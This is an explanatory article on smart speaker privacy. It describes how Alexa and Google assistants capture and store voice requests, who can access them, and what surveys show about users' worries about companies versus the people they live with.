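# Privacy concerns about smart speakers: threats from companies, threats from other people, and trust

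## What does a smart speaker record, and who can get at it?

A smart speaker is a voice-controlled loudspeaker with microphones. A voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri or Google's assistant, interprets what people say and answers them. This software runs largely on the maker's servers. Amazon introduced its Echo speaker in 2014, and Google, Apple, Microsoft and several Chinese companies brought out rivals. People mostly use the assistants to play music, look things up and control lights and other appliances.

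It is hard to know how many people this involves, because the large figures come from the companies. Amazon (2026) said in October that "hundreds of millions" of customers were using the new version of Alexa. Customers can also reach Alexa through a phone app or a website, so this is not a count of speakers or of homes that have one. *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (Schönherr, Golla and colleagues, 2020) reports that by 2019 Amazon had sold more than 100 million devices with Alexa built in, but that total includes headphones and soundbars.

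A smart speaker in a kitchen or bedroom picks up more than commands. Some of this can reach institutions (the maker, its contractors, app developers and the state), and some can reach people nearby, such as a partner, a guest or a colleague. Researchers call worries about the first group institutional privacy concerns and worries about the second social privacy concerns.

An imaginary user who shares a flat says to the Echo in the kitchen, "Alexa, remind me at nine every evening to take my sertraline." Sertraline is an antidepressant, so anyone who hears or reads that request learns something about her health. Her flatmate bought the Echo and set it up, so the flatmate is the account holder. The account holder controls the speaker through their account and can usually see its history and settings.

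### From the wake word to the answer

While an Alexa speaker waits for its wake word, "Alexa", its microphones are on and it checks incoming sound on its own processor. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, by default the speaker sends no audio to the company's servers until it detects the word or somebody presses a button.

Schönherr and colleagues, a group of German security researchers, checked this from the inside. They gained full control of a first-generation Echo and decrypted the traffic between it and Amazon. A request went through these steps:

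1. Software on the speaker gives the sound a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be the wake word. Anything above 0.57 counts as a match. A score between 0.1 and 0.57 is a "near miss", and no audio leaves the device. During music or a call, the bar for a match drops to 0.43.
2. On a match, the light on the speaker comes on and audio starts streaming to Amazon, including roughly half a second from before the wake word.
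3. Amazon's servers run their own, more powerful check for the wake word. If they don't find it, they order the speaker to stop.
4. If they do find it, they transcribe the request and work out a response. This is the point at which "take my sertraline" becomes a line of text on a company server.
5. The servers send back the spoken answer as a sound file and tell the speaker to stop sending microphone input. The light goes off when the answer ends.

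At nine o'clock the speaker says the reminder out loud.

The Echo that the researchers opened sent sound only while its light was on, so it did not stream the household's conversation all day. Traffic patterns suggested the same for the other brands they examined, except for Xiaomi's speaker, which seemed to upload near misses for the wake word with its light off. The Echo was running software from October 2019, and the exact thresholds may well have changed since then, but Amazon's current FAQs describe the same order of events.

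### When the speaker wakes by mistake

Wake word detection is inexact, so speakers sometimes activate by mistake. To measure how often, Schönherr and colleagues put 11 speakers in a soundproof chamber, a metre from a loudspeaker, and taped a light sensor over each indicator light. They played 24-hour samples of television shows, news and recorded speech twice each. They then replayed each suspected false activation ten times, and two reviewers confirmed that nobody had said the wake word or a related one.

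Thirteen days' worth of English audio produced 100 accidental triggers for "Alexa", 80 for "Computer", 67 for "Amazon" and 43 for "Echo", the four wake words then available on Amazon's speakers. Google's speaker had 23, Apple's HomePod had 9 and Microsoft's Cortana had 198. Most were caused by phrases that sound like the wake word, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa" or "a city" for "Hey Siri", but a car horn in *The Simpsons* also triggered Alexa.

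For "Alexa" that comes to about eight false activations a day if a television plays speech at close range for 24 hours, so a normal home should see fewer. The amount of speech uploaded each time matters as much as the number of errors. When the server check caught an error, an Echo had still uploaded a second or two. The servers missed about half of the errors, depending on the wake word, and then the upload could easily run to ten seconds or more, which is long enough to include a flatmate's question about someone's medication. Microsoft's servers did far better and let through only eight of Cortana's errors.

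Stray speech can also reach the company when the speaker has not misheard the wake word. When a customer joins Alexa+, the current version of Alexa, Amazon switches on Follow Up Mode on compatible Echo devices, which lets the user keep talking after an answer without repeating "Alexa". Amazon concedes that the system can misjudge whether speech is meant for it, for instance when someone asks a question and then turns to speak to another person in the room. If our user sets her reminder and then tells a visitor that the doctor has doubled her dose, that remark may go to Amazon too. Google also keeps the microphone active briefly after some requests to Gemini for Home, its new assistant. The 2020 trigger counts do not measure errors of this kind.

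### What stays in the account

Once the request is over, a copy remains. Amazon's version is a page called Review Alexa History, where the account holder can play the recording, read the transcript and see Alexa's reply. Google's is Home History, which holds the text of requests. Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* and Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*, together with the companies' longer help pages, set out these terms:

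| | Alexa, including Alexa+ | Gemini for Home |
|---|---|---|
| Audio of requests | Amazon stores it unless the account holder chooses not to save recordings | Google stores it only if the user opts in |
| Transcripts | Amazon stores them; the account holder can choose automatic deletion after 3 or 18 months | Google stores them for 18 months by default; users can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
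| With saving switched off | Transcripts stay for 30 days after the last request in a chat | Activity stays for up to 24 hours |
| Training AI models | Amazon uses customers' interactions | Google uses saved activity while Home History is on |
| Human review | People review an "extremely small sample" | Reviewers may read interactions, but get audio only with separate consent |
| Advertising | Requests can shape personalised adverts; users can opt out | Google does not use requests to show adverts |

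The advertising row reflects a change in Google's policy. With the older Google Assistant, Google reserved the right to use the text of a request, but not the audio, to personalise adverts.

Even after someone deletes the sertraline recording and its transcript, Amazon may keep records of what Alexa did in response. Amazon says this is partly so that reminders keep working. A reminder could not go off without its stored content, so the name of the drug can outlast the recording of her saying it. TechRadar's *Amazon Alexa stores voice recordings for as long as it likes* quotes an earlier statement by US senator Chris Coons, who objected that Amazon's answers left open whether transcripts survived the deletion of a recording. Amazon now says that it deletes the two together.

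The companies also differ in whose history they save the request to. Amazon files recordings under the account tied to the device, which in this flat belongs to the flatmate. Google's Voice Match feature tells household members apart by voice, and if someone has set it up, Google saves their requests to their own account. An unidentified guest gets no Home History. Google says that it stores guests' transcripts temporarily and does not train its models on them.

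### Who could find out about the sertraline

The simplest way for a smart speaker to leak private information is to say it aloud. When it announces a reminder in the kitchen, for example, anyone there can hear it. This requires no malfunction or stored data, and Google warns households about it in its terms for Gemini for Home.

The flatmate can open the Alexa app the next morning and play the recording, even if she wasn't in the kitchen. Households with children use this access on purpose. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, brought a case against Amazon over children's Alexa recordings, and the company settled. Amazon responded publicly that it kept the recordings until parents deleted them, both to give parents "insight into their children's use of Alexa" and to improve its services.

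A person at the company may also hear the request. In the summer of 2019, the press reported that the manufacturers' employees were listening to recordings to transcribe and label them. Many of the companies paused the work after an uproar, according to Schönherr and colleagues, but human review is part of both current products. Amazon gives the example of a reviewer who notices that Alexa mistook Austin for Boston in a weather request. A reviewer could also be given the sertraline request, to check whether Alexa got the drug's name right. Amazon describes the amount reviewed as "extremely small" but gives no figure.

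App developers can also receive the text of what a user says if she uses a skill, a third-party app that runs on Alexa. If a medication tracker handles her reminder, for example, its developer can get the text but not the recording, and deleting her Alexa history doesn't delete the developer's copy. If a request doesn't name a skill, Amazon may send its content to several and launch the one that seems to fit best, so she may not have chosen the app herself. Alexa+ may also pass on relevant details from earlier conversations. In Amazon's example, a music service making a holiday playlist receives the detail that the customer had been discussing snorkelling gear and beaches. The evidence on malicious developers comes from an experiment, not a known crime. Researchers showed that malicious skills with names that sound like those of genuine skills could exploit transcription errors, so that a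 user asking for one app got the other.

Police can seek a smart speaker's recordings from the company that stores them instead of going to the owner's home. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants*, by Seymour, Zhan and colleagues (2023), notes that police took steps to use Alexa recordings in a murder trial. The case led legal scholars to examine more closely how weakly the law may protect data that a device collects at home and a company stores elsewhere.

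Anyone within earshot, including an intruder, can wake a smart speaker. Its voice profiles personalise answers but were never meant as a security measure, and a similar voice or a recording can fool them. In 2015, researchers got Google's assistant on a phone to respond to "cocaine noodles" in place of "OK Google", and described how an attacker could use such sounds to send a text or place a call. A stolen account password would be worse for the user, because it gives access to their whole history.

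### What Alexa+ and Gemini for Home change

Both new assistants run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which has made them more dependent on the maker's servers. Some Echo owners used to have a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which processed the audio of requests on the device. Amazon withdrew it on 28 March 2025. BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* quotes the company's explanation that its generative AI features "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud". Amazon switched owners who did nothing to "Don't save recordings", which still sends the audio to Amazon but deletes it after processing.

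Before its removal, the setting worked on three Echo models for US customers with the device in English, and Amazon said under 0.03% of customers used it, UNB reported. Nothing has replaced it. Some Echo devices can still carry out simple commands, such as switching on a light, while the internet connection is down, but they upload the recording when the connection returns.

The assistants also store more than they used to. Alexa+ customers can share documents, link their email and ask Alexa to remember things. If our user says "remember that I started sertraline in May", Amazon saves it as a note. Amazon warns that anyone using the household's devices may be able to access such notes.

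*VoxPrivacy* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model can keep one person's secret from another. It contains 7,107 short spoken test items in English and Chinese, in which one speaker confides something and a later voice asks about it. In the easiest version, the first speaker forbids the model to tell anyone. In a harder one, she says "let's keep this between us", and the model should answer her and refuse everybody else. In the hardest, she gives no instruction, and the model has to infer from the content, such as a worry about medical results, that only she should hear it again.

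When the correct answer depended on who was asking, most of the openly available models were right about half the time, no better than chance. The stronger commercial models, two versions of Google's Gemini, still fell short when they had to recognise a secret unprompted. Most of the audio was synthetic, but the models showed the same failures on a smaller set recorded by 18 volunteers. Extra training on similar examples improved one model considerably, so the weakness looks fixable. The Gemini models tested were older ones, and the researchers did not test the consumer versions of Alexa+ or Gemini for Home, which may have added safeguards.

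Some smart speakers also use cameras. In October 2026 Amazon began selling a version of its Echo Studio speaker with a camera, which can recognise a cereal box that someone holds up and lets the owner look in on the room from a phone. Google's speakers can describe what the household's security cameras have recorded. Paying subscribers can ask "What happened while I was at work today?" and get a spoken summary. Droid Life (2026) reported that Google was extending this feature beyond the United States in June. In a flat with that equipment, our user could reveal her prescription just by leaving the packet on the kitchen table.

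## What separates institutional from social privacy concern?

The distinction between institutional and social privacy comes from research on Facebook. In the late 2000s, young people puzzled commentators by saying they cared about privacy while posting a great deal about themselves, a mismatch researchers call the privacy paradox. Kate Raynes-Goldie, then writing a doctoral thesis on Facebook, suspected that the mismatch arose partly from what people meant by privacy. American surveys since the late 1970s had mostly covered what governments, banks and other businesses do with personal data. Someone who worried mainly about her boss or her ex reading her profile could therefore appear unconcerned in such a survey.

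### The Facebook studies

Raynes-Goldie's *Aliases, creeping, and wall cleaning* (2010) draws on a year of fieldwork among Facebook users in their twenties in Toronto. According to her thesis, *Privacy in the Age of Facebook* (2012), she started in January 2008 with six early adopters who already knew her and each other, then followed introductions until she had a core group of ten and seven more people at the edges. For six months she attended their social events, interviewed them and watched how they used the site, and for another six she kept in touch with them online.

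Her participants rarely used the word "privacy", but they made an effort to control what other people could see. A newspaper editor deleted the messages on his Facebook wall one by one each week because he didn't like others reading them. His boyfriend called himself "Awesome Andrew", which broke Facebook's rule on real names. Another man, who regularly posted about binge drinking, didn't know what to do when a police officer he knew through work sent him a friend request. Some participants also "creeped", or looked through the profiles of people they disliked.

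They paid much less attention to Facebook itself. Several people told Raynes-Goldie that their privacy was safe because they didn't share much, unaware that the company tracked things like whose profiles they viewed most.

She called what they were protecting social privacy, meaning control over what others learn about you and which parts of your life overlap. Institutional privacy concerns how organisations collect, store and use data. In *Youth Don't Care?* (2011), a paper for Canada's privacy commissioner, she put more weight on what other people disclose about you. That applies to speakers too, since a flatmate can mention your medication to Alexa as easily as a friend can post an unflattering photo of you. Judith DeCew had described a related idea earlier, in 1997, as "expressive privacy", the freedom to shape one's own identity without ridicule or pressure from peers.

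Young and Quan-Haase took up the distinction in 2013, surveying 77 university students and holding 21 interviews in which students walked a researcher through their own Facebook profiles. According to *Privacy protection strategies on Facebook*, a Journalist's Resource summary of the study, nearly 80% of participants controlled who could see photos tagged with their name, and 77% restricted access to their wall. Only one interviewee expressed concern about what Facebook might do with the information. Unlike some of the Torontonians, these students seldom used false details to protect their privacy, and those who gave them were usually trying to be funny.

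These are small studies of young people, one of them within a single circle of acquaintances, so they don't show how common the attitudes were. They may also understate how much people worried about the company. Raynes-Goldie points out that Facebook gave users settings to control what other users saw but no way to stop the company collecting their data, and people may stop mentioning a worry they can't act on. Going through someone's profile page in an interview also encourages them to talk about who looks at the page.

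*Social Privacy In Networked Publics*, which draws on 163 interviews with American teenagers between 2006 and 2010, also focuses on other people and treats privacy as control over a social situation. But Facebook is designed for showing things to other people and smart speakers aren't, so there is no reason to assume that speaker users will rank threats from companies and from other people the same way Facebook users do.

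### Horizontal and vertical privacy

Some researchers call privacy from other people "horizontal" and privacy from institutions, such as companies and governments, "vertical". It is hard to say who coined the terms, but Quinn and Epstein were using them by 2018. *Disentangling the paradox of the privacy paradox on social media* (Wang, Dienlin and Metzger, 2026) takes its version from Bazarova and Masur's *Towards an integration of individualistic, networked, and institutional approaches to online disclosure* (2020). That review tried to combine three bodies of research that had developed largely separately: research on individuals' control over their information, on exchanges between people, and on risks from platforms, providers and governments.

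The terms "social" and "institutional" usually match "horizontal" and "vertical", and Wang, Dienlin and Metzger treat the two pairs as similar. They can differ because "horizontal" and "vertical" describe who the other party is, while Raynes-Goldie's "social privacy" describes what a person wants to protect. If Amazon's recordings leaked and our user's colleagues found out about the sertraline, the problem would be vertical because the company failed to protect her data, but the damage would be to her standing at work. Raynes-Goldie thought educators should make this connection by showing young people how a data leak could harm their reputation.

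"Vertical" also suggests that power comes only from institutions. In the shared flat, the flatmate controls the account and our user doesn't, so their relationship is unequal even though it is classed as horizontal.

### Changing who receives the reminder

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity lets researchers examine privacy problems without first sorting observers into two groups. She developed it in 2004 in response to surveillance in public places. American privacy principles mostly guarded against government intrusion, protected sensitive kinds of information and gave the home special protection, but they rarely covered someone watching you in the street. Nissenbaum proposed that every social setting has its own norms about information, and that a flow of information respects privacy when it follows those norms.

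Lutz and Newlands (2021), in *Privacy and smart speakers*, use two kinds of norm from the theory. Norms of appropriateness cover what people may share or ask about in a given setting, so a teacher who asks students about their sexual orientation breaks one. Norms of flow cover where the information may go. A doctor who tells a patient's neighbour about the patient's illness breaks a norm of flow, even though it was appropriate for the patient to tell the doctor.

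In 2010 Nissenbaum named five parameters that describe any such flow. For the request "remind me at nine every evening to take my sertraline", they are:

- Sender: our user, who says it.
- Subject: the person the information is about, who is also our user.
- Information type: a prescription, and by implication something about her mental health.
- Recipient: whoever ends up with the information.
- Transmission principle: the terms on which it passes. She gave it in order to get a reminder.

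We judge the flow of the same sentence about the same person differently depending on who receives it. If the information reaches only the software that sets the reminder, it has gone where she intended. If it reaches her doctor, who wrote the prescription, little has changed. Sharing it with a flatmate she barely knows is different, though sharing it with a flatmate who is also her closest friend may not be, because Nissenbaum holds that close relationships have few general norms about what is appropriate to share. An advertiser could use the information to sell her things, and a police officer could use it in an investigation.

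In practice, changing the recipient usually changes the transmission principle as well. A police officer gets the recording through a legal demand, a reviewer gets it under the terms of service, and a flatmate gets it by being within earshot. Lutz and Newlands also point out that a smart speaker can send data to several recipients at once, so a single request can respect the norms with one recipient and break them with another.

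The theory is less helpful where people haven't settled on a norm. Most of us know what a doctor may repeat, but there is no comparable rule about whether a flatmate who owns the Alexa account may scroll through its history.

### Why the flatmate and the company pose different threats

Our user knows her flatmate well enough to guess what the flatmate would think about the sertraline and whether she would tell anyone. She doesn't know which Amazon employee, if any, will review the request. She can also check who is in the kitchen before she speaks, but has no similar way to see what happens on a server.

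The consequences also look different. If the flatmate finds out, it could lead to an awkward conversation, gossip or the end of a friendship, and our user would probably know why. If a company adds the request to a commercial profile, she might see different adverts and never connect them to something she said in the kitchen. Raynes-Goldie believed her participants gave so little thought to institutional threats partly because social threats were immediate and tangible.

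Our user can also bargain with her flatmate, by asking her not to look through the history or suggesting they move the Echo to another room. Amazon offers customers settings but can remove them, as it did with on-device processing. Beyond those settings, a customer can accept the terms or stop using Alexa. Our user doesn't even have that choice, because her flatmate set up the account and accepted the terms for the household's speaker.

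None of these differences is absolute. The flatmate can play a recording in her own room without our user knowing, just as a reviewer at Amazon can. Bargaining also depends on the relationship. A lodger may not feel able to make demands of a landlord who owns the speaker, and someone with an abusive partner may not dare to make any.

### Cases that fit badly

Hackers are the most obvious problem for this distinction. Lutz and Newlands divide privacy concerns about speakers into seven types and count hackers as strangers, on the social side. Wang, Dienlin and Metzger also class strangers as horizontal. This makes sense if the test is whether the observer is an individual or an organisation. But our user has no relationship with a hacker to damage, and she can't ask one to be discreet. Amazon's security and the flatmate's password protect her history from hackers. If she fears hackers, it is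 largely because she doubts that Amazon and the flatmate will keep the data safe, so her fear seems closer to institutional concern than the social label suggests.

Some people feel that Alexa itself is somebody in the room, and may hesitate to say things in front of it for that reason. Lutz and Newlands treat this as a social concern too. They draw on a long line of research on how people apply human traits to computers, and they note that owners often think of the Echo as being Alexa. The term "social" describes the feeling accurately but is misleading about where the information goes, because whatever Alexa hears in a request goes to Amazon. Someone could feel at ease with the voice, or watched by it, without thinking about the company behind it.

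Newer assistants complicate this further because they can remember what people tell them. If an assistant repeats our user's secret to a housemate who asks, it becomes the sender of information between them, and the concern is social in the ordinary sense, whether or not anyone thinks of the assistant as a person. The failures in the *VoxPrivacy* tests were of this kind.

An employer can raise both social and institutional privacy concerns. Wang, Dienlin and Metzger's survey lists employers and coworkers with friends and family under horizontal privacy, and puts corporations under vertical privacy. A boss who looks at your profile is therefore horizontal, but may also be acting for a corporation. One of Raynes-Goldie's participants described a colleague who managed her organisation's relations with the Middle East, was Facebook friends with other staff, and had joined a Facebook group that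 denied Israel was a country. The participant wrote to their boss and asked for a policy on where private life ended and work began, so what one colleague had noticed on another's profile became a matter for the organisation.

An employer can raise either kind of concern, depending on how it gets information from the speaker. If a manager walks past and hears the sertraline reminder, the concern is social, as it would be with any other colleague, though the manager also has power over her job. If the employer runs the speaker's account and keeps its history as company records, the concern is institutional, even if the same manager reads those records.

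The last case is a partner who looks through the history. The worry is clearly social, because the observer is a person. Yet the partner wasn't in the room and can hear or read the request only because a company kept the recording and transcript and showed them to the account holder. The speaker's design also matters. Amazon and Google differ in whose account they save a request to, so the same couple could have a smaller problem with one speaker than with the other.

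This seems best described as a social concern with an institutional cause. The user is afraid of a person, and calling the concern institutional would hide that. But if we call it only social, we leave out the company's part and make it look like something for couples to sort out themselves.

### Two categories or a list of recipients?

The best argument for separating the two categories is that doing so explained why some Facebook users seemed careless about privacy when they were actually careful about a different audience. Researchers could easily make the same mistake with smart speakers. If our user whispers her request so that the flatmate won't hear it through the wall, she protects her privacy from the flatmate but not from Amazon. A researcher who asked only about Amazon would miss this precaution.

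The evidence that these are separate attitudes is more mixed. In early 2023, Wang, Dienlin and Metzger surveyed 1,398 American adults who use social media. People who worried more about other users (horizontal concern) also tended to worry more about institutions (vertical concern). The correlation was 0.63, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, but the two concerns still passed a statistical test of whether they were distinct. The precautions people took against other users and against institutions were harder to separate. They correlated at 0.68, and the precautions against institutions failed the same test.

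Their detailed results fit poorly with a clean split between institutional and social concern. Concern about other users correlated with precautions against other users at 0.21, and with precautions against institutions at 0.22. Whom someone worried about was therefore a poor predictor of whom they took precautions against. This single survey relied on self-reports about social media, so it doesn't settle how speaker owners behave, but it suggests that some people are more cautious than others, whoever is observing them.

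The argument for listing recipients separately is that each category contains very different threats. Wang, Dienlin and Metzger concede that their pair of terms oversimplifies, since the same person may feel differently about the government and about advertisers. Apthorpe and colleagues (2018), whose work Lutz and Newlands describe, tested how people judged 3,840 possible flows of information from smart home devices. The least acceptable recipients were intelligence agencies, internet service providers and the owner's own social media account. A post on that account would reach friends and acquaintances, so the least acceptable recipients were both institutional and social. The owner's consent, which neither pair of terms captures, also made a large difference.

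A list makes questionnaires longer and has no obvious stopping point, since even "household members" can be divided further, into sisters and landlords for example. Two categories are good enough for describing broad patterns if researchers say which people and which institutions they asked about. Otherwise their results can be hard to interpret. If a speaker owner says that she isn't worried about "other people", she may trust everyone she lives with, or she may never have heard of the history page.

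## Which source of threat worries users more?

Smart speaker owners tend to say they worry more about companies than about the people they live with. The most detailed evidence comes from Lutz and Newlands, who asked British owners about seven possible observers separately. Other surveys mostly agree that advertisers and unfamiliar companies bother people a lot, while partners and close family bother them least. The ranking of observers in between, including flatmates, is much less settled.

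### The British survey

Lutz and Newlands surveyed smart speaker users in late October 2019 through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. They kept 367 respondents, whose average age was 36. Of these, 58% were women and 57.5% had a degree or similar qualification. The main results cover the 336 who mostly used an Amazon Echo (263 people) or a Google Home (73).

Respondents rated between four and eight privacy risks for each of seven possible observers, from 1 (no concern at all) to 5 (very high concern). The study classed three observers as social (household members, strangers such as hackers, and the speaker itself) and four as institutional (the company, its contractors, third-party developers and the government). Respondents were most concerned about contractors and third-party developers and least concerned about household members.

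| Average concern, 1 to 5 | Echo users | Google Home users |
|---|---|---|
| Household members | 1.69 | 1.78 |
| Contractors | 3.14 | 2.93 |
| Third-party developers | 3.14 | 3.15 |

Users worried most about contractors listening to private conversations, which scored 3.44 among Echo users and 3.11 among Google Home users. A score of 3 means moderate concern, so even the top-ranked worry was fairly mild. The gap between contractors and household members is far too large to be due to chance, but the scores for contractors and developers are so close that their order probably means little. Echo and Google Home users didn't differ significantly on any of the seven concerns.

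Lutz and Newlands acknowledge that their questions didn't separate how likely a risk seemed from how bad it would be. Our user might be almost certain that her flatmate will hear the sertraline reminder but not mind very much. She might also think a contractor is very unlikely to hear it but hate the idea. She could answer "moderate concern" in both cases.

### Worry and precautions

The same respondents said how often they took 16 precautions, from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). The precautions fell into three groups:

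- Technical precautions, such as muting, unplugging or covering the speaker, averaged 1.76.
- Data precautions, such as reviewing or deleting recordings and changing the account password, averaged 1.64.
- Social precautions, such as speaking quietly near the speaker or avoiding sensitive topics, averaged 1.44.

Most owners did very little to protect their privacy. Even the most common precaution, turning the speaker off when not using it, averaged only 2.13, and 72% of owners never turned it off for a serious or private conversation.

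Lutz and Newlands then used regression to see which worries went with which precautions. Regression compares people who differ in one worry but are alike in everything else in the model. The model included the other six worries, reasons for using the speaker, frequency of use, internet skills, age and income.

Owners who worried more about the company took more technical and data precautions. Lutz and Newlands are inconsistent about whether these owners also took more social precautions. They list only the first two kinds in the results section but all three in the discussion. Owners who worried more about household members took more data and social precautions, but not more technical ones. Worry about contractors, developers or strangers had no significant link with any of the three. People who worried more about the government took fewer data precautions, which Lutz and Newlands think could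 be a sign of fatigue or cynicism.

It seems odd that people's behaviour was linked to worry about the observer that concerned them least, but not to worry about the two that concerned them most. One explanation is that people act when they can see how acting would help. Our user can lower her voice so that her flatmate doesn't hear, and know whether it worked. But she can't tell whether she deleted a recording before a reviewer got to it.

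Another possible explanation is statistical. People who worry about contractors probably worry about developers and the company too, and when worries overlap this much, it is hard to separate their effects in a regression. The overlap was greatest for worry about developers. Its variance inflation factor, a standard measure of this problem, was 3.27, which means that the other variables in the model could account for about 69% of the variation in that worry. That is within the usual limits, and Lutz and Newlands didn't consider it severe, but it makes the lack of a significant link weaker evidence that no link exists.

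In a footnote, the researchers reported that the sum of the three social concerns predicted all three kinds of precaution, while the sum of the four institutional concerns predicted none. This may be partly because, among the institutional concerns, worry about the company was associated with more precautions and worry about the government with fewer. Someone who saw only the combined scores could conclude that people don't act on their worries about institutions, and would miss the company result.

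None of this shows that worry causes precautions, because Lutz and Newlands surveyed people only once. Taking precautions could also cause worry. For example, an owner who opens the history page to delete something may be startled by how much is there, and only then start to wonder who else has looked. The models also explained only 23% of the variation in technical and data precautions and 31% in social ones.

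### What a low average can hide

Some Echo users could have been highly concerned about household members even though the average was only 1.69. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread, was 1.00. A hypothetical group of 100 owners would produce the same two figures if 59 had no concern, 22 had low concern, 12 moderate, 5 high and 2 very high. Other patterns would fit as well, so we can't tell how many of the real respondents had high or very high concern.

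How much users worry also doesn't show how much danger they are in. Lutz and Newlands cite reports of abusers using Echo devices against their partners, and warn that a minority of users might have "serious and valid" concerns that the average doesn't reflect. A woman whose partner secretly plays back her recordings may even report no concern, because she doesn't know that he can.

The average also counts a point of concern equally, whoever it is about. Thousands of people who are moderately uneasy about contractors will outweigh a handful who are afraid of a partner, even though contractors will probably never do anything to most of those thousands. The survey is therefore good evidence of what a typical owner worries about, but poor evidence of which threat does the most harm.

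### Other studies that changed the recipient

Four other projects asked people about different recipients of their data. *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues, 2018) covers eight kinds of smart home device, including voice assistants such as the Echo. *Privacy Norms for Smart Home Personal Assistants* (Abdi, Zhan and colleagues, 2021) covers only voice assistants and the companies and people around them. Kühtreiber's doctoral thesis, *A Cross-Cultural Investigation of Privacy Perceptions Regarding Concerns, Responsibility, and Understandability* (2025), includes two large vignette studies, in which people respond to short descriptions of situations whose details the researcher varies. For *Privacy across the boundary* (2026), Zhang, Liu and colleagues asked people in China how risky it felt for data to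 travel further from the speaker.

| Study | Participants | Measure | Order found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lutz and Newlands | 336 UK users | Concern, 1 to 5 | Household members lowest; contractors and developers highest |
| Apthorpe and colleagues | 1,731 US adults, 36% with a smart home device | Acceptability, −2 to 2 | Immediate family most acceptable; intelligence agencies, internet providers and the owner's social media least |
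| Abdi and colleagues | 879 users and 859 non-users | Acceptability, 1 to 5 | Among people, partners most acceptable, visitors and neighbours least; among organisations, advertisers least |
| Kühtreiber | Users and bystanders in Germany and the UK | Concern in vignettes | Most people concerned about the manufacturer, third parties and the state |
| Zhang and colleagues | 412 adults in China | Perceived risk, 1 to 7 | Third-party companies riskier than the provider; household members not tested |

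The table supports Lutz and Newlands's ranking at both ends. In the American study, average scores for sharing data with immediate family stayed above neutral, between 0.49 and 1.38, whatever conditions the researchers attached. Scores for intelligence agencies ranged from −1.52 to 0.58, reaching 0.58 only when the owner had consented. But the only people on the list of recipients were immediate family, the owner's doctor and whoever reads the owner's social media. The researchers considered flatmates and guests only as people whose data a device might collect, and left them for later work.

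Abdi and colleagues studied ten kinds of relationship. Each participant judged 24 scenarios, such as sharing their frequently played music with a partner or a visitor. The researchers dropped neutral answers and estimated how much each recipient changed the odds that people would call sharing the information acceptable. Compared with visitors in general, the odds were about 26 times higher for a partner, nine times for a parent, six times for a housemate, five times for a close friend and three times for a housekeeper. The odds were no higher for neighbours than for visitors.

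The researchers also searched for simple rules that held about two-thirds of the time or more. People judged information flows to visitors unacceptable 88% of the time, to neighbours 87%, and to advertising agencies 86%. Among these least acceptable recipients, social and institutional ones were therefore rated about the same. Flows to a partner were acceptable 71% of the time. No rule emerged for housemates in either direction, which suggests that people disagree about them or that their judgment depends on the information.

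The type of information matters a great deal in our user's case. Participants judged flows of voice recordings to other people unacceptable 78% of the time. The researchers also call this category command history, and it is close to what the flatmate can open in the Alexa app. The figure covers all ten relationships, including neighbours and visitors, so it would presumably be lower for housemates alone. Even so, it casts doubt on the idea that people don't mind what others in the home can find out through a speaker. Respondents may say they aren't concerned about household members but still object when told exactly what a household member could get.

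Participants' willingness to share data also varied too much between organisations to treat them as one group. Participants were more willing to share data with a skill that needed it, such as a taxi app that needs an address, than with the assistant's provider. They were much less willing to share it with a skill that didn't need it. Lutz and Newlands's high score for "third-party developers" may therefore mostly be about skills that don't need the data. Participants were about as willing to share data with the police as with the provider, which is hard to reconcile with any simple ranking of companies and governments.

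Abdi and colleagues analysed people and organisations in separate models, so we can't use their figures to judge whether a housemate is more or less acceptable than Amazon as a recipient of data. The models do suggest that people think about the two differently, focusing on what a neighbour would learn about them but on what a company would do with the information. After the recipient's identity, the type of information mattered most when the recipient was a person, and the conditions for sharing it mattered most when the recipient was an organisation. People found it much more acceptable for an organisation to receive their data if they were told the purpose and could review or delete the data.

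The differences in the Chinese study were much smaller. Zhang and colleagues found an average perceived risk of 4.59 when data stayed on the device, 4.66 when the provider had it and 4.85 when third parties did. The increase from provider to third parties was statistically significant, but only a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale. People apparently saw a fair amount of risk in owning the device at all, and who received the data added a little to it. The language was more dramatic in follow-up interviews with 40 of the participants, one of whom compared a provider that passes data on to "hiring a bodyguard who then invites strangers into your house".

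Participants in that study also rated data that moved around their home network as no riskier than data that stayed on the speaker (4.55 against 4.59). They rated the risk higher only when data went out to the internet. If people treat the home as a single safe zone, they may overlook the other people in it. In our example, that zone includes the user's flatmate and the phone on which she can play the recording.

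Kühtreiber found that bystanders, like users, were mostly concerned about institutions. There were significant differences between Germany and Britain, and between kinds of user, so this pattern isn't equally strong everywhere. Kühtreiber also found a trend towards greater concern among younger people, which goes against most earlier research. Abdi and colleagues had found the opposite, with older participants slightly less accepting, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of age.

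The recipient also mattered a great deal to American respondents when the data belonged to bystanders. In *Who Cares?*, Frik, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked 761 people about domestic workers, people in shared housing, overnight guests and Airbnb visitors. The recipient and the purpose affected their answers more than any other factor the researchers varied. Respondents were also less willing to accept data sharing from a smart speaker than from a smart camera or door lock.

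Lutz and Newlands surveyed only people who used a smart speaker, and people who distrust the makers may never buy one. In *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018) interviewed 17 users and 17 non-users, and some of the non-users had avoided the speakers because they distrusted the companies. The users had few privacy concerns and largely trusted the companies, mainly because they had to trust them to use the product. Some users thought they were too uninteresting for anyone to listen to.

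Including non-users might well have changed the scores in Lutz and Newlands's survey, but studies with larger samples suggest that it probably wouldn't have changed their order. In Apthorpe and colleagues' survey, people with smart home devices were only slightly more accepting than people without, and no condition was acceptable on average to one group but unacceptable to the other. In Abdi and colleagues' study, non-users were a little more accepting than users, for both people and organisations.

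### Did the 2019 news raise the scores?

Lutz and Newlands conducted their survey a few months after the press revealed that people were listening to smart speaker recordings. That risk scored highest in the survey, and the news coverage very likely contributed to the result.

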